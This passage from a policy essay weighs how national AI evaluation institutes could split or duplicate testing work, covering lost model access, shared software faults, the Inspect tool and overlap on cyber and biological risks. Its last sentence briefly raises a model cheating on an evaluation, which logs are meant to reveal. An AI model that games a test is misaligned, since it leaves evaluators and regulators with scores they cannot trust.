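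The example also assumes that the institutes trust each other's results, share them and measure the same thing, and that neither loses access to the models. The Network has a poor record of sharing results for unreleased models. A cyber test adds to the total even if the UK does not share its results, but Kenya benefits only if it sees them. For now, members can rely on specialists mainly for methods and for tests of public models, whose results can be shared without revealing developers' secrets.

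Comparability is easier to achieve, though it takes work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. A partner can use this record to find out why two scores differ, but not to determine whether a score is dangerously high.

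### When a specialist loses access

Suppose the large institute in the example has probability *p* of losing access for a whole year to the models it needs for cyber tests, while the small one keeps its access. If each institute divides its time equally, they can expect 20(1 − *p*) + 2 cyber tests in total. If the small institute specializes in languages, they can expect 24(1 − *p*). The two figures are equal when *p* is one half, so specialization produces more cyber tests on average if the large institute is more likely to keep its access than to lose it.

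In the worst case, however, the large institute loses access. Two institutes that divide their time equally would then still complete two cyber tests, while specialized institutes would complete none, because the small one would have no experienced cyber testers to take over. For a serious danger, the difference between two tests and none matters far more than the difference between 24 and 22. The Future Society's warning about relying on partners was therefore reasonable, even though specialization would usually be better.

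But a second tester helps only if it can get access when the first cannot. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, no organisation outside the United States had it, so a cyber team in Canada or Japan could not have tested it any more than the British team could. The natural substitute was the US center, which might have had the model but needed its own government's permission to share its findings. For a model on sale in Europe, the AI Office could be a better substitute because it can demand access by law. Any capable member could step in to test an open-weight model.

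A network could protect itself against losing access by choosing a second tester whose access comes from a different source. Dividing subjects by expertise alone might not provide this protection, because the best-qualified substitute for a British tester may depend on the same American decision.

### Repeated tests and shared mistakes

Specialization looks efficient in the example partly because the example treats a repeated test as no more useful than any other. But repeating a test can reveal mistakes. In the Network's first exercise, Singapore's initial score on a mathematics test was more than six points too low because of its software settings, and its testers discovered this only by comparing results with the Americans and the British. If Singapore had been the only specialist in mathematics, the others would probably have accepted the lower score.

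Suppose, again with invented figures, that each institute misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If two institutes test the same model and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If half of each institute's misses come from a fault in software or test questions that both use, a second test cannot catch those, and both will miss the ability about 11% of the time. A second test still helps, but much less than if the institutes had worked independently.

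Thurnherr similarly warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes share so much or avoid duplication so thoroughly that nobody checks the methods. She adds that a strategy may be harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. Araujo and colleagues defend redundancy between public bodies more generally, as an additional safeguard.

Not every test is worth repeating, because each repeated cyber test takes the large institute three weeks that it could spend on a model nobody has examined. Repetition makes more sense when a mistake could be disastrous, the method is new, or the first result is surprising.

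### Small members and language work

If a small institute always does the work it is currently best at, it may never learn to do anything else. The division of labour in the joint exercises gives some reason for this concern. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Kenya and Canada are the only members not documented as having run a model in any of them. Kenya was one of four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the exercise on AI agents, and the only one of the four that did not also run models.

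The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. Canada is rich, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Kenya also did more than translate, since its fraud tasks brought regional risks into the exercise. But a member that cannot run a model depends on others to put its ideas into practice and cannot check their results itself.

In the numerical example, the small institute could still run one cyber test a year for practice. This would take ten team-weeks, and the two institutes together would complete only one fewer cyber test, 23 instead of 24, and the same number of language tests. If practice then halved the time the small institute needs for a cyber test, to five team-weeks, both institutes could go back to dividing their time equally and still complete 24 tests of each kind. They would match the output of full specialization without depending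 on each other for a whole subject.

Real institutes may not improve so quickly, and a cyber team needs more than practice. But some published plans do allow members to learn. CSIS expected members' roles to change as they matured, and Adan and colleagues suggested opening working groups to observers who wanted to build expertise. The Network could go further by having a smaller member run the models in part of each exercise while a larger one checks its work.

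### Whether a regulator can rely on someone else's test

Specialization is harder for the AI Office than for any other member, because the office would probably want to repeat any decisive test itself before acting against a developer. The mutual recognition that The Future Society proposed would therefore save developers less work in the EU than elsewhere.

EU law also gives the office a reason to avoid repeating tests needlessly. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service, has applied the legal principle of proportionality to AI evaluations. Under this principle, a test must be suitable (it provides enough information about a specific risk) and necessary, and its benefits must justify the burden. A developer could argue that a second test is unnecessary if a competent institute has already run a good one. The argument would be weak if the first test had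 used an older version of the model or answered a different question.

The office could still rely on partners for part of the work. Under the EU's code of practice, developers' evaluations should be reproducible, and a foreign institute could make its own test easier to reproduce by supplying its code and settings. The office could then use the partner's result to decide where to look and repeat only the part its case depended on.

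France offers a model for dividing the work within a single legal system. INESIA is to develop metrics and test protocols that help the regulator apply the AI Act's rules on matters such as robustness and cybersecurity, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. The regulator can use these methods while still being responsible for its decisions. The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a separate European testing body would work in much the same way, as long as the law let the two bodies share developers' confidential documents.

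### Inspect as a shared tool

Members can also save effort by sharing tools, without any of them giving up a subject. The best example is Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. When the institute released Inspect in May 2024, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, who hoped the software could be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes".

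Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes now use Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, abandoned its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and said that some of the features would have taken it months to build. This is the UK institute's account of its own product, but Apollo's decision to switch is good evidence that the software saves work.

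In 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working practices needed around Inspect. It covers the tests, the isolation of dangerous code, connections to model providers, researchers' workspaces and the computing power to run the largest open-weight models. The institute suggests that other organisations could use the guide as a plan for "building their own AISI". A new institute that did so could avoid many early mistakes and spend more of its budget on specialists.

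*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that Inspect lets countries share the capacity to evaluate even where they do not share authority. Its main limitation is that free software cannot give Kenya the right to test an unreleased model. It also does not provide the virologists, chips or secure rooms that some tests require. Pooling staff and money would help with these, but members have done much less of that than of sharing software.

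Errors in a widely used tool may also spread. If Inspect misread one kind of answer, every institute using it could report the same wrong score. Open-source code reduces this risk because hundreds of people can find and correct faults. Members could also run some of their repeated tests on Moonshot, the Singaporean alternative, which would make the same fault less likely to affect both results. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that could limit the cost of these extra tests. It ends an evaluation once the estimates are precise or stable enough and continues it where they remain uncertain.

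### Deliberate overlap on the gravest risks

Members could specialize in most subjects while at least two institutes still test for dangers that could kill many people or disable essential services. The British and American institutes already both test for cyberattack risks. They assessed GLM-5.2 separately and Kimi K3 together. The separate tests protected better against mistakes because each team made its own choices before seeing the other's result, although both used Inspect.

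If members repeated each other's tests, the Network would lose some of the tests it gained from specialization. Few members have enough experts in biological or cyber risks to repeat a difficult test, and fewer still have access to unreleased models. Britain and the United States are the obvious pair to run these tests, but a dispute between their governments could remove one of them. Adding the AI Office would help with models sold in Europe once the office had enough skilled staff.

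The institutes would also have to decide which parts of a test to keep the same. The Network's guidance says that evaluators who compare results should always score answers the same way, but may use different prompts when they want to find out what a model can do. Two institutes could therefore agree on the tasks and scoring in advance, then try separately to get the best performance from the model. If their scores differed, the higher one would usually be the better guide to the danger, provided the logs showed that the model had not cheated.
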